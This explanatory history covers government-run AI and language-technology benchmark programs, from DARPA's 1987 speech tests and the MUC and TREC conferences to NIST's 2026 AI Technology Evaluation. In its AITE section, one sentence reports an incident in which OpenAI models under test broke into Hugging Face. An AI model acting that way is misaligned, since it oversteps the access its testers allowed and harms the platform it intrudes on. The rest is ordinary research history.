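# How government-run benchmark programs have steered research and national rivalry

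## What is a government-run benchmark program?

A government-run benchmark program is a recurring test in which a government body defines a task for computer systems, supplies or holds the data, scores the entries and reports the results. Governments have run such tests since the 1980s, on speech recognition, translation, face recognition, video surveillance and, more recently, the general-purpose AI models that companies sell to the public. Some programs pay their entrants or award prizes. In others, companies and universities take part even though they receive only a score and a listing in a published table.

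A government-run benchmark program is built around a benchmark, which *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) defines as a combination of data and a metric that a community of researchers has adopted as a shared way to compare methods. Anyone can publish a benchmark, but a government also provides funding, a schedule and an organiser that doesn't enter a system of its own. Such programs follow the common task method, which organises research around one shared task, shared data and one automatic score, with regular comparison of all participants. DARPA, the US defence department's research funder, adopted this method in the late 1980s, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026).

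### The parts of a program

In 2021 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the US Commerce Department, held a speech recognition contest called OpenASR21. It is a useful example of a government-run benchmark program because NIST's *OpenASR21 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2021) describes nearly every part in detail.

The sponsor decides which problem to fund. In this case the sponsor was IARPA, the research funder of the US intelligence agencies, which wanted to sort through large volumes of material in little-studied languages. In DARPA programs, the sponsor divides the rest of the work among other organizations. Cieri (2005), in *HLT Evaluation*, described the usual arrangement, in which research groups build the systems, a data center collects and distributes the recordings or texts, and a separate body, often NIST, does the scoring. Together they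 decide on the task, the schedule and the metric.

The task definition turns a broad goal into a question with a right answer. IARPA wanted analysts to find what matters in foreign speech. OpenASR21 tested a narrower task, mainly transcribing recorded telephone calls, in 15 languages that included Pashto, Somali and Guarani. In a presentation of its evaluation process, which runs from planning through a dry run to the formal test, NIST said, "Choosing the right task and metric is key".

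For each language, NIST gave the teams about 10 hours of transcribed speech for training, 10 hours for development and 5 hours for the test. Teams could use the development set only to adjust settings and check their progress. In the compulsory part of the contest, the training set was the only speech they could train on, so that a better score pointed to a better method rather than more recordings.

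Teams were not allowed to listen to the test audio. They ran their finished systems on it and sent the output to NIST. They could not examine the recordings even after the contest, because NIST wanted to be able to reuse them. Ten of the languages had the same test sets as in the 2020 contest, so results from the two years could be compared. NIST relied on a signed agreement to keep the test set unseen, since the teams had the audio on their own machines and only the correct transcripts stayed on NIST's server.

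Sequestered test data, in the strict sense, are items that the organiser keeps from developers so that nobody can train a system on them. Under NIST's *ActEV TRECVID Evaluation Plan* (2019), which covers detecting activities in video, NIST uses its own hardware to run the entrants' software on hidden footage. NIST's *Speaker Recognition Sequestered Evaluation (SRSE) 2024* (2024) likewise requires developers to submit their programs in packaged form.

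An automatic metric lets a computer score the results without human judges. The standard metric for speech recognition is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words in a transcript divided by the number of words actually spoken. Suppose someone says these 20 words: "the committee will meet on Tuesday morning to discuss the new harbour budget before members vote on it next month". The system writes: "the committee will meet on Thursday morning to discuss the new harder budget before the members vote on next month". Two words are wrong (Thursday, harder), one is missing (it) and one is added (the), so the word error rate is 4/20, or 20%.

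Word error rate = (2 wrong + 1 missing + 1 added) / 20 spoken = 4/20 = 20%

Because added words count as errors, a system that outputs many extra words can have an error rate above 100%. The rate also depends on the reference transcripts, which are made by people and can contain mistakes. In one broadcast collection, NIST's *ASR Metrics* put the error rate of human-made closed captions at 10.3%. *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (Faria, Janin and colleagues, 2022) corrected the reference transcripts of a famous speech test and departed from the official counting rules. With these changes, the record for a research system dropped to 2.3%, and even commercial systems scored below 5%. A difference of a percentage point or two between rival systems can therefore come from the reference transcripts as easily as from the engineering.

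An independent body does the scoring because developers who score their own systems can pick a test that flatters them. The scores are published side by side, but NIST forbids participants in its GenAI program to use their rankings in advertising, and it imposed a similar ban in a speaker recognition challenge that opened in 2020. Every GenAI participant must also send someone to a workshop after the evaluation to explain how its system works. Teams that scored badly learn there what the better teams did and can copy it before the next round.

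### One cycle: NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

On July 27, 2026, NIST (2026) announced the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). Its first three tests are for vision-language models, which take in both pictures and text. PYMNTS, in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, discussed the launch alongside a July incident in which OpenAI models that were being tested broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That incident could not have prompted the tests' design, because NIST had written the specifications for all three by the end of May.

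An AITE cycle starts when a "data provider" submits a dataset that others cannot access, with a meaningful task to perform on it (NIST 2026). In return, the provider learns how well leading models do the task. NIST publishes a specification of the task and the metric but withholds the test items. Entry is voluntary and open to any developer who accepts the rules, and NIST tests models in the order they arrive. It gives the model each test item with a written prompt, compares the answer with the key, and computes a score with a margin of uncertainty. NIST posts the scores on a public leaderboard with the model's name, and its *AITE Overview* promises a summary report at least once a year. Testing of outside models was due to begin in August 2026.

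NIST tried out the testing system on one unnamed, openly available model released in autumn 2025. The table combines the task descriptions with the scores in NIST's *AITE Test Results*. Lower scores are better on all three tests.

| Test | What the model gets | What it must answer | Test items | Example model's score (95% interval) | Score without looking at the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
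| Quantum dot control | An image from an electrical measurement | The probability that it shows no dot, one dot or two | 641 | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) | 0.22 at most |
| Human genome variant curation | A picture of a stretch of DNA data and a list of variants | Whether the whole list is correct | 10,000 | 0.56 (0.55 to 0.57) | 0.50 |
| Public safety event recognition | Three frames from a video | Whether they show a public safety event | 3,000 | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10) | 1.00 |

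The last column takes some arithmetic to interpret. Quantum dots are tiny semiconductor structures that trap single electrons, and tuning them by hand is slow. For each image, NIST (2026) takes the difference between the model's three probabilities and the correct ones, squares each difference and averages the three squares. If the image certainly shows two dots, the correct answer is (0, 0, 1). A model that always assigns one third to each option scores (1/9 + 1/9 + 4/9) / 3, or 0.22. The example model did worse than that. It also did slightly worse than flipping a coin on the genome test, for which NIST (2026) deliberately chose difficult regions. It did well on the public safety test, where NIST (2026) scales the score so that 1 is the best a system could achieve by giving the same answer every time.

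We can infer little about what the best models of late 2026 can do from one 2025 model. But the two poor results show that the tests leave room for higher scores, and NIST plans to add harder tasks as models improve. NIST's question-and-answer page, *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, warns against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks.

NIST's plans for AITE also leave out two parts of the older design, shared training data and a workshop. The teams in OpenASR21 all began with the same 10 hours of speech, whereas a company enters AITE with a finished model trained on whatever data it could collect. The leaderboard can show which model is better at reading a genome picture but not which method made it better, and rivals have no scheduled workshop where they could find out.

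### Two ways for a score to mislead

Contamination is the presence of test items in a system's training data, which inflates its score. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together let a benchmark score serve as an estimate of performance on new cases: the test data are independent of the model, the items are independent draws from one population, and there are enough of them. Contamination violates the first condition. It was easier to prevent when researchers trained each system from scratch on one part of a dataset and tested it on the rest. If a model is trained on much of the public internet, its training data may include any published test and its answers. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard* (2025) therefore argues for a stricter standard, under which no test item may closely resemble anything in the training data. Sequestration, or keeping test items secret,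 helps, but it becomes less effective with use because every score a developer receives reveals a little about the hidden items. Freiesleben and Zezulka say that such feedback does not always spoil the estimate but can widen the margin of error considerably.

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for improving it, even if nobody cheats. In the sentence about the committee, writing "Thursday" for "Tuesday" sends people to the meeting on the wrong day, while the stray "the" does no harm, yet each adds the same 5 points to the word error rate. A team judged by that score has equal reason to fix either mistake and will sensibly work on whichever is more common. Unlike contamination, which makes the score itself wrong, this effect can leave the score accurate but less closely tied to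 what the sponsor wanted. Users of AI models seem to have noticed the gap. Hardy and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners in the United States and found that a low benchmark score could stop a model's deployment, but a high one did not guarantee it. So few interviews are evidence of distrust, but they don't measure how far scores have drifted.

### Who takes the test, and why

Governments run at least five kinds of program, and entrants have different things at stake in each. In a test of funded contractors, the sponsor pays research teams and uses the scores to judge the work it funded. IARPA's MATERIAL program worked this way, and its tasks included transcribing, searching and summarising foreign-language material. A test open to all costs the sponsor less and attracts people it does not fund. OpenASR21, a smaller public offshoot of MATERIAL, was an open test, and AITE is another.

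Prize contests award money for results. Real World Data Science's *Food for Thought* (2023) describes a small one with a first prize of $30,000, held inside a secure data facility that the US Census Bureau had set up. The final judges weighed innovation and transferability alongside the automatic scores.

Tests of commercial products help buyers, including the state, tell good products from bad. The *i-LIDS user guide* describes one that the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, has run since 2006 for software that monitors surveillance video and raises an alarm when, for example, a vehicle is parked illegally. The fifth kind is a state's assessment of another country's models, such as the tests of Chinese models by CAISI, the AI testing center at NIST. A state can run such tests without the developer's application or consent, especially if the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can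 download its trained parameters and run it.

### Capability, danger and safeguards

AITE is a capability test, which measures how well a model performs a task, although Defense One (2026) described it as "focused on AI model safety analysis". Reading genome images badly does not make a model dangerous. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a system can do something seriously harmful, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. A safeguard evaluation measures how well a system's protections, such as training it to refuse certain requests, prevent misuse. A model's skill at hacking does not determine how strong its safeguards are, so a result on one of these evaluations cannot substitute for a result on the other.

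In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced US models, as Stanciuc reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). Anyone can read AITE's specifications, but the White House had still not released its framework's text in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). One reason to treat a hacking test differently is that a high score may worry one official about a model and make another want such a tool before a rival state has it.

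Governments openly want their tests to move research. The Home Office set up its video scheme to stimulate the development of such systems, and NIST expects AITE to help accelerate innovation in AI. The history of these programs has to answer two questions. The first is whether the tests lead researchers to build things they would not have built anyway. The second is what governments do when a ranking puts them ahead of a rival, or behind. In July 2025 the White House titled its AI policy plan "Winning the Race", though strictly a competition is a race only if developers or states give up safety to gain speed. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), the plan names NIST in more than 25 actions, including support for the science of evaluating AI models.

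## Why did US agencies begin to fund research through shared tests?

US agencies turned to shared tests in the 1980s because two earlier rounds of spending on language technology had ended in arguments over whether the systems worked. The first round paid for machine translation, mainly of Russian scientific papers, and the second for speech recognition. In both cases, funders and researchers had not fully agreed beforehand on how to judge the systems.

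### John Pierce's two attacks

The most damaging critic of both fields was John Pierce, an executive at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T. Pierce had played a key role in two of the earliest communications satellites and sat on the President's Science Advisory Committee in the mid-1960s, according to Caltech's oral history *John R. Pierce*. In 1964 he became chairman of the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which advised the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation on machine translation.

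ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) reported that the US government had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related work in ten years and still had no system that could translate general scientific text without human help. A Georgetown University project tried to produce useful output in 1962, after eight years of work, but needed people to correct it. The corrected translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human ones. A system based on Georgetown's translated "guinea pigs" as "the maritime piglets" in an article on space biology. The report also cited an experiment in which people read Russian physics papers 21% more slowly in uncorrected machine translation than in human translation, with 29% lower comprehension.

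In January 1954, Georgetown and IBM demonstrated a machine translation system on short sentences such as "They prepare ammonite". The committee found that output more readable than the samples from 1964 and later. It was more readable because the demonstrators had used simple or selected sentences, and the committee called early results of this kind "deceptively encouraging".

The committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation", but it did not ask the government to abandon the study of language by computer. Pierce thought such research deserved $2.5 million to $3 million a year, and the committee's list of work to improve translation began with practical methods for evaluating it. Readers mostly remembered the negative finding about machine translation. Nelson (1967), reporting on it in *Science*, wrote that the committee did not advocate further spending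 on machine translation research. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, judged that the committee's report ended substantial US funding for machine translation for about twenty years.

Pierce attacked speech recognition in "Whither Speech Recognition?", a 1969 letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. He argued that people understand speech largely by guessing from what they already know, so a machine that could type out whatever anyone said would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of English. Furui (2015) reuses Pierce's title and repeats his example of a conversation on a noisy train, which a native speaker can follow but a fluent foreigner cannot.

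Pierce also accused researchers of misleading their funders. *Fred Jelinek* (Liberman, 2010) quotes him as writing, "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamour." His more useful complaint, about method, was that the work "has been an experience, not an experiment." He said the typical researcher built an elaborate system that did very little or failed in some obscure way, and nobody gained clear knowledge from it.

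Bell Labs stopped its speech recognition research for several years, according to Furui. Liberman, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania, considers the letter even more devastating than the 1966 report, because most American researchers retreated to very limited problems or stayed out of the field. But two years after the letter, DARPA committed $15 million to speech recognition.

### A numerical target and a disputed result

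Lawrence Roberts, who ran DARPA's computing office, started the Speech Understanding Research program in 1971 against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). He wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anyone. His advisers, including the AI pioneer Allen Newell, recommended 1,000 words, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people on a restricted subject. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and planned to follow it with a second five-year project.

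The advisers also set numerical goals for accuracy and speed. They counted semantic errors, in which the system misunderstood the speaker's meaning, because a system can get a word wrong and still respond correctly. Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* compares the goals with the results of Harpy, a system his group at Carnegie Mellon University first demonstrated in September 1976.

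| | Goal set in 1971 | Harpy in 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
| Speech | Connected speech from many speakers | Connected speech from men and women |
| Semantic errors | Under 10% | 5% |
| Speed | A few times slower than the speaker, on a very fast computer | About ten times faster than the goal |

Reddy called the program one of the few times a five-year prediction in AI came true on time and within budget. Other researchers, including some of DARPA's own managers, believed it had failed. The National Research Council explains that the dispute was over how the program had handled the tests, since nobody had worked out the full details of testing at the start. One system, a joint effort by two contractors, was never tested.

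A system's error rate could depend on its grammar, the set of rules for which words could follow which. A strict grammar makes the task easier because it leaves few candidates for the next word. Reddy reports that Hearsay-II, a second Carnegie Mellon system, had a semantic error rate of 16% with the same simple grammar as Harpy, and 26% with a more complex grammar and the same vocabulary. The goals that Reddy lists gave a number for the size of the vocabulary but not for the difficulty of the grammar, so two contractors could both work with 1,000 words and face very different tests. Hearsay-II was also tested on sentences from its training data.

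Harpy's results also depended on the speakers. The system compared speech with sound templates made for each person. In a test on spoken digits, the error rate rose from 2% to 7% when the group used general templates.

DARPA ended the program without paying for the second five years. IBM and other companies continued their own research.

### Competition with Japan brings the money back

DARPA began funding speech recognition on a large scale again in 1984, as part of a much broader program called Strategic Computing. Two years earlier, Japan had launched its Fifth Generation project, a government effort to build a new kind of computer for artificial intelligence. The article *Project START* says commentators called the project "Japan's challenge", and it lists new computing programs in the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe as responses. Supporters of Strategic Computing used the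 fear of Japan to lobby Congress for research money.

DARPA also justified the program on military grounds. Its plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), opens with "certain critical problems in defense". DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, made his case to Congress with three military applications: an autonomous land vehicle, a pilot's associate and battle management (Good Science Project, *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*). He wanted politicians with no technical training to see what they were paying for. We can't tell how much Congress would have approved without the Japanese project. DARPA spent over $1 billion on Strategic Computing between 1983 and 1993, according to War on the Rocks. Japan's project had moved away from artificial intelligence by 1989 (Los Angeles Times, 1989).

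National rivalry therefore came before the shared tests and was one reason US agencies funded them. DARPA's contractors took their first common speech test under the new program in March 1987.

### The tests of March 1987

The idea of a fixed test came partly from IBM. Fred Jelinek, who joined the company in 1972, had his speech group compare algorithms using the same training and test data and an automatic score. Liberman regards this approach as an answer to Pierce because it made the work an experiment. Charles Wayne brought the common task method to DARPA, where he started a new speech recognition program in 1986 and extended the comparison from algorithms to whole research groups.

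Wayne had earlier work to build on. In 1985, David Pallett of the National Bureau of Standards (NBS), which became NIST in 1988, had published a paper on testing speech recognizers. Pallett's *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (1987) also cites a Strategic Computing draft on evaluation from December 1985. The National Research Council traces the new attention to rules to the quarrel of 1976, after which DARPA's managers and the researchers they funded agreed on methods and criteria in advance.

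Two contractors, Carnegie Mellon and the company Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), took the test. Their systems had to recognize spoken sentences about naval resources, with a vocabulary of roughly 1,000 words that included "PACFLT", for Pacific Fleet. BBN had written about 2,800 sentences, and Texas Instruments had recorded people reading them. The contractors received the test recordings in the last week of February.

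Each test set had 100 sentences. For systems meant to work with any speaker, NBS chose ten people and ten sentences from each, 836 words in all. For systems trained on particular voices, it chose four people and 25 sentences from each. The original plan called for 1,200 sentences for each kind of system, but in January the participants decided they didn't need so many, given how long the systems took to process them.

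Three people also visited both laboratories and read 30 sentences each. Two of them were supposed to wait after each sentence until the system had recognized it. In half an hour, the systems got through only three to five sentences.

Contractors had to report results with and without a grammar, and could change nothing else between the two runs. Without a grammar, any of the 1,000 or so words could come next, so nobody could make the task easier by choosing stricter rules. The 1971 goals had no such requirement. Pallett's procedures also defined what counted as a word. "Hong-Kong" was one word and "Bering Strait" two, and a system had to write the year 1987 as "nineteen eighty seven". Otherwise, two laboratories could have given the same transcript different scores.

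The test was still less strict than OpenASR21, NIST's 2021 speech contest. NBS picked the recordings, but the contractors scored their own output with their own software and gave NBS the data after the meeting. The only word score they had to report was the percentage of spoken words that the system got right, which did not fall when the system added words. The 20-word sentence about the committee in the previous section would have scored 85% correct, although its word error rate is 20%.

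Both contractors already had the text of every sentence from which NBS drew the test, so only the recordings were new to them. Pallett noted that some of the grammars had been adapted to that set of sentences. He also allowed contractors to rerun the test material to compare grammars or algorithms, though he acknowledged that such extensive reuse amounts to training on the test.

### Why the method lasted

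Many researchers disliked the tests at first. Liberman recalls that the frequent evaluations made them feel as if they were back in kindergarten. He and the computer scientist Kenneth Church have given the best-known account of why the method won researchers over. Both took part in the work they praise. Liberman founded the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes data for such tests, and Church was a leading advocate of statistical methods in language research. Their accounts are not independent, since they have also written together, in *The Future of Computational Linguistics* (Church and Liberman, 2021).

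In their view, the scores protected funders against exaggerated claims. A contractor could no longer rely on a few well-chosen sentences, as Georgetown and IBM had in 1954. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, wrote that no other kind of program could have won funding in America at the time. But large-scale funding returned in 1984, three years before the first scores, so their claim is hard to accept unless the promise of tests was enough. The scores more plausibly helped to sustain funding. Liberman argues that proof of gradual progress justified stable funding for several decades, even when the technology had no highly successful product.

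Automatic scoring also changed daily work. A researcher could alter one part of a system, run it on development data and keep the change if the error rate fell. Researchers who had objected to official tests twice a year began to test themselves every hour, Liberman has told audiences. Small gains add up under this routine. If each of 50 changes removes 3% of the remaining errors, 78% of the original errors are gone by the end:

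1 − 0.97^50 = 0.78

The March 1987 test was too small to detect steps of that size. A system with a word error rate of 5% would make about 42 mistakes in 836 words, and 3% of 42 is about one word. Later, larger data collections let researchers measure finer differences. Liberman judged that by 2010 speech recognition and machine translation were workable in many applications without any major breakthrough, but his account alone is not enough to establish how much of that progress the tests caused.

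The tests attracted groups that DARPA did not fund, including AT&T, Cambridge University and the French laboratory LIMSI. Newcomers got a well-defined task and the data to work on it, and they could learn from their competitors. In a 2011 abstract for an AAAS scientific meeting, Liberman described the tests as an attempt to prevent fraud that turned out to be very good at spreading technical knowledge. The National Research Council likewise found that every participant quickly adopted the most successful techniques, though it added that this may have narrowed the range of approaches.

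Wayne's skill may be another reason the funding lasted so long. Church remembers him as a broker who found out where everyone stood before he proposed anything, and who looked for government agencies that needed the research. In a 2002 speech, *Human Language Technology*, Wayne invited more outside groups to take part. He said DARPA could not pay them directly, but it paid to run the evaluations. DARPA could influence the work of laboratories it did not fund by choosing the task and paying for the test.

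## Which capabilities were built because a government chose to test them?

Researchers developed speech recognition, information extraction, text search and machine translation largely around tests that US agencies designed. All four fields were older than the tests, but the agencies decided which version of each problem researchers worked on. Many of the tasks, methods and scores outlasted the programs.

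### Speech recognition

Resource Management, DARPA's naval task of March 1987, was the first in a series. Each new task removed a limitation of an earlier one, and word error rate remained the main score. By 1991 NIST scored every group's output with the same software, whereas in 1987 the contractors had scored their own.

In the Resource Management test, people read out sentences such as "List all cruisers and their fleet identifications", drawn from a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997) reports that the lowest error rate for systems using a grammar fell from about 20% to 3.6% over roughly four years. Without a grammar, the best system in February 1991 still had an error rate of 17%, according to *Session 2* (Pallett, 1991). A human listener who took a version of the test missed 3 of 2,561 words.

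Kubala, Bellegarda and colleagues noted in *The Hub and Spoke Paradigm for CSR Evaluation* that a falling error rate was convincing evidence of progress because the task stayed the same for years. But Doddington complained in *CSR Corpus Development* that the task's language was artificial, that people read aloud instead of speaking naturally, and that systems didn't have to understand anything. DARPA's next task, the Air Travel Information System, addressed all three complaints by having people ask about flights in their own words and requiring a complete system to find the answers in a database.

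Spontaneous speech was much harder to recognize than the size of the vocabulary suggested. Researchers measure the difficulty of a task partly by its perplexity, roughly the number of words a system must choose between at each point. In February 1991 the main set of air travel questions had a perplexity of 22 by one team's measure, against 60 for the naval sentences of Resource Management with its grammar. Yet the lowest error rate was 15.7% on the air travel questions and 3.6% on the naval sentences. One traveler said "uh" 24 times in 12 sentences. *Benchmark Tests for the DARPA Spoken Language Program* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1993) reports that the lowest error rate on air travel questions had fallen to 4.3% by November 1992.

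Researchers now wanted hundreds of hours of speech to train their systems, but spontaneous speech was expensive to collect and transcribe. DARPA's planners therefore had people read aloud from the *Wall Street Journal*. The planners already had about 50 million words of the newspaper in electronic form, and the text each person read could serve as the transcript. The intended use was dictation.

The committee had meant most of the test speech, unlike the training speech, to be spontaneous. But in late 1993 both main tests used read sentences, which saved money on data and made the task easier. Only the company BBN entered the optional test on spontaneous dictation. Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues reported in *1993 Benchmark Tests for the ARPA Spoken Language Program* that BBN's standard system had an error rate of 14.2% on read sentences and 24.7% on spontaneous dictation.

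Telephone conversation was harder still. For a collection called Switchboard, pairs of people talked on the phone about a set topic, such as credit cards. A recognizer that was among the best on the *Wall Street Journal* had an error rate of about 67% on these calls. Lippmann describes an experiment that helps to explain why. Speakers held similar conversations and later read the transcripts aloud. The error rate was 52.6% on the conversations and 28.8% on the readings, although the words were the same.

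The table gives the lowest error rates that Lippmann and NIST's reports record for each task.

| Task | Speech | Vocabulary | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource Management | Read sentences about ships | 1,000 words | About 20% (late 1980s) | 3.6% (1991) |
| Air travel | Spontaneous questions | Under 2,000 words | 15.7% (1991) | 4.3% (1992) |
| *Wall Street Journal*, smaller test | Read sentences | 5,000 words | 5.3% (1992) | 4.9% (1993) |
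| *Wall Street Journal*, larger test, then other business news | Read sentences | 20,000 words, later 65,000 | 15.2% (1992) | 6.6% (1995) |
| Switchboard | Telephone conversation | No fixed limit | About 67% (early 1990s) | About 40% (1996) |

NIST used new recordings in each round, so some of the change from year to year came from the speakers. In the largest test in late 1993, the three speakers out of ten with unusually high error rates were also the three fastest talkers. The 6.6% for business news depended on a good microphone worn close to the mouth. With a cheap one, the same system's error rate rose to about 24%, while a panel of human listeners stayed below 1%. On Switchboard, individual human transcribers had an error rate of about 4%. Current systems have far surpassed the scores from all four fields. For example, HyperAI's *Speech Recognition On Wsj Eval92* lists an error rate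 of 1.3% on a *Wall Street Journal* test from 1992.

Much of the technology stayed in use after the program ended. In *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, Huang, Baker and Reddy (2014) give most of the credit for progress in speech recognition to statistical learning, together with large shared collections of speech and faster computers. The main statistical tool was the hidden Markov model, which treats speech as the output of a chain of unseen states and estimates from recordings how likely each state is to follow another and to produce each sound. Researchers already had such models in the 1970s, but the shared data let them train and compare larger ones. When neural networks took over part of the work after 2010, engineers kept units of sound defined for the older systems.

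All three writers had built systems of this kind. One of their examples is Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a dictation program for personal computers that took 15 years to develop under Baker. He and his co-authors attribute its success to simplified algorithms that could keep up with a speaker on an ordinary desktop machine, rather than to a lower error rate. DARPA's main rankings, however, didn't reward speed. In 1993, some groups found the largest vocabulary so slow to process that the organizers let them take the 5,000-word test instead.

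The capability also spread beyond the United States. In late 1993 the French laboratory LIMSI had the lowest error rate on the larger *Wall Street Journal* test, 11.7%, and Cambridge University had the lowest on the smaller one. LIMSI's lead over Cambridge on the larger test was not statistically significant, but both laboratories had caught up with the Americans by using American data.

### Information extraction

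Information extraction means turning ordinary text into entries in a database. The US Navy wanted to analyze military messages automatically, and one of its research centers started the Message Understanding Conferences (MUC) in 1987, with DARPA's support. Researchers could attend only if they had entered a system in the evaluation.

At the first conference each group chose its own output format, so nobody could compare the systems formally. By 1989 the organizers had settled on a form with ten blanks, such as the type of event, the time and the place. Each system had to fill in the form from messages about naval sightings and battles. In 1991 the organizers switched to news reports of terrorism in Latin America. One report described the kidnapping of a Colombian senator, and the correct form listed the victim, the date, the city and the drug traffickers who had claimed responsibility.

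To score the forms, the organizers worked out two measures, recall and precision. Recall is the share of the correct answers that a system finds, and precision is the share of its own answers that are correct. Suppose a system must mark and label the people, organizations and sums of money in this sentence, adapted from a later MUC text: "Mr. Dooner met with Martin Puris of Ammirati & Puris about McCann's acquiring the agency with billings of $400 million." The answer key has five items: Dooner, Martin Puris, Ammirati & Puris, McCann and $400 million. The system finds all but Ammirati & Puris, but it labels McCann, an advertising agency, as a person, so three of its four answers are correct.

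Recall = 3 correct / 5 in the key = 60%

Precision = 3 correct / 4 given = 75%

The F-score combines the two:

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 = 0.67

A simple average would overrate a very cautious system. A system that marked only Dooner would have 100% precision and 20% recall, which average to 60%, but its F-score would be only 33%.

The forms became more complicated each time. In 1993 the form for reports of international joint ventures had 47 blanks, and the instructions ran to more than 40 pages. Most teams spent six months adapting their systems, and the best overall result was 57% recall with 64% precision. In *Design of the MUC-6 Evaluation*, Grishman and Sundheim recount doubts that many real users could justify half a year's work for each new subject, when much of it was useless for any other. They also describe a concern that systems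 relied more on local word patterns than on deeper analysis of the text.

In December 1993 DARPA called researchers and officials together to plan the next round. They wanted a task that would be useful immediately, that worked on any subject and that computers could soon do accurately. The planning committee came up with the "named entity" task, in which a system marks the names of people, organizations and places in a text. The final version added dates, times, sums of money and percentages.

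The committee also proposed three tests of deeper understanding. A system would choose the right sense of each word, map the grammatical relations in each sentence, and work out which phrases referred to the same thing, such as "Mr. Dooner" and "he". In 1994 volunteers tried to write answer keys for a short newspaper article. They struggled to apply the dictionary's fine distinctions between word senses consistently, and almost every complicated sentence raised a new question about grammar. The committee kept only the third task, called coreference, partly because its problems looked the easiest to fix. Scoring required answers that annotators could agree on, so the committee dropped the other two tasks, even though researchers had considered both abilities basic to understanding language.

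Two annotators agreed on coreference only about 80% of the time, and most of the seven systems that attempted it in 1995 found between 51% and 63% of the links. Named entities were far easier to identify. Sundheim's *Overview of Results of the MUC-6 Evaluation* reports that half of the 20 systems had F-scores above 90%. The best, from the company SRA, reached 96.42%, while one human annotator measured against another scored 96.68%.

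Sundheim called identifying common types of names "largely a solved problem", but the test had only 30 articles, all from the *Wall Street Journal*. When SRA converted the text to capital letters, its system's F-score fell by nearly 10 points because capitalization no longer distinguished names from other words. Some systems also mistook "60 pounds", the weight Mr. Dooner had lost on a diet, for British money.

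Sekine writes in *Named Entity* that the term "named entity" came from these conferences and is now widely used. The *Biography of Ralph Grishman*, who led the 1995 planning committee, describes named entity recognition and coreference as standard tasks. Of the four cases, this is the clearest example of a committee creating a research problem. Researchers had extracted facts from medical records and naval equipment reports before 1987, but the committee made marking names a separate task with its own data and score. NIST continued the work from 1999 in the Automatic Content Extraction program.

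### Text search

Intelligence analysts also had to find the right documents first. NIST and DARPA started the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) in 1992 as part of Tipster, a government program that also paid for some of the MUC work. Researchers already had shared collections for testing search methods, but these were small. The British Cranfield collection from the 1960s had 1,400 summaries of scientific papers, few enough for people to check them thoroughly against each question. TREC began with about 740,000 documents, mostly news stories and government texts.

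NIST gave each team the documents and 50 topics, each describing what a user wanted to know. For each topic, the team's system returned up to 1,000 documents, most promising first. The main score, average precision, is higher when a system puts relevant documents near the top. For example, if three documents are relevant and a system lists one of them first, another third and the last not at all, its score is the average of 1/1, 2/3 and 0. Each fraction is the share of documents that are relevant, counting from the top of the list down to that relevant document, and the missing document counts as zero.

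Average precision = (1/1 + 2/3 + 0) / 3 = 0.56

To compute this score, NIST had to know how many relevant documents existed, including those that a system failed to find. It estimated this by pooling. For each topic, NIST took the top 100 or so documents from many of the systems, removed the duplicates and had a person judge the rest. It treated all other documents as irrelevant, assuming that a document was probably irrelevant if many different systems all left it out of their top results.

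In 1999 the main TREC task had about 528,000 documents and 50 topics, so checking every document against every topic would have taken 26.4 million judgments. NIST's assessors made about 87,000, or roughly one for every 300 possible pairs, because the competitors had in effect done most of the searching for relevant documents.

Pooling can penalize a new kind of system, because the answer key marks as wrong any relevant documents that no earlier system found. Justin Zobel, an Australian computer scientist, examined the TREC results in 1998 and concluded that the pools had missed many relevant documents, which made recall look better than it was. He also found that comparisons between systems still appeared reliable. The pools were therefore good enough for a contest between systems, but not for an analyst who must find every document on a subject.

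Because the judgments were reusable, researchers could test a new idea on an old collection without paying anyone to read the documents. At City University in London, a team used the early TREC rounds to develop BM25, a formula that ranks a document by how often it contains the query's words, giving more weight to rare words and correcting for document length. BM25 became a standard method, and developers of newer search systems still compare their work with it. TREC continued after Tipster ended in 1998, and NIST later commissioned a study of TREC's economic return.

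### Machine translation

DARPA returned to machine translation in the early 1990s, long after the ALPAC report, with a program that relied on people to rate the translations. Rating was slow, so a team could not learn overnight whether a change to its system had helped, which speech researchers had been able to do for years.

NIST's *Benchmark Tests* dates the agency's machine translation tests from 2001. They were part of TIDES, a DARPA program to let English speakers find and use information in foreign languages. TIDES began before the attacks of September 11, 2001, which made Arabic more urgent. The tests concentrated on news in Arabic and Chinese, the languages in which the government had too few translators for the material it collected.

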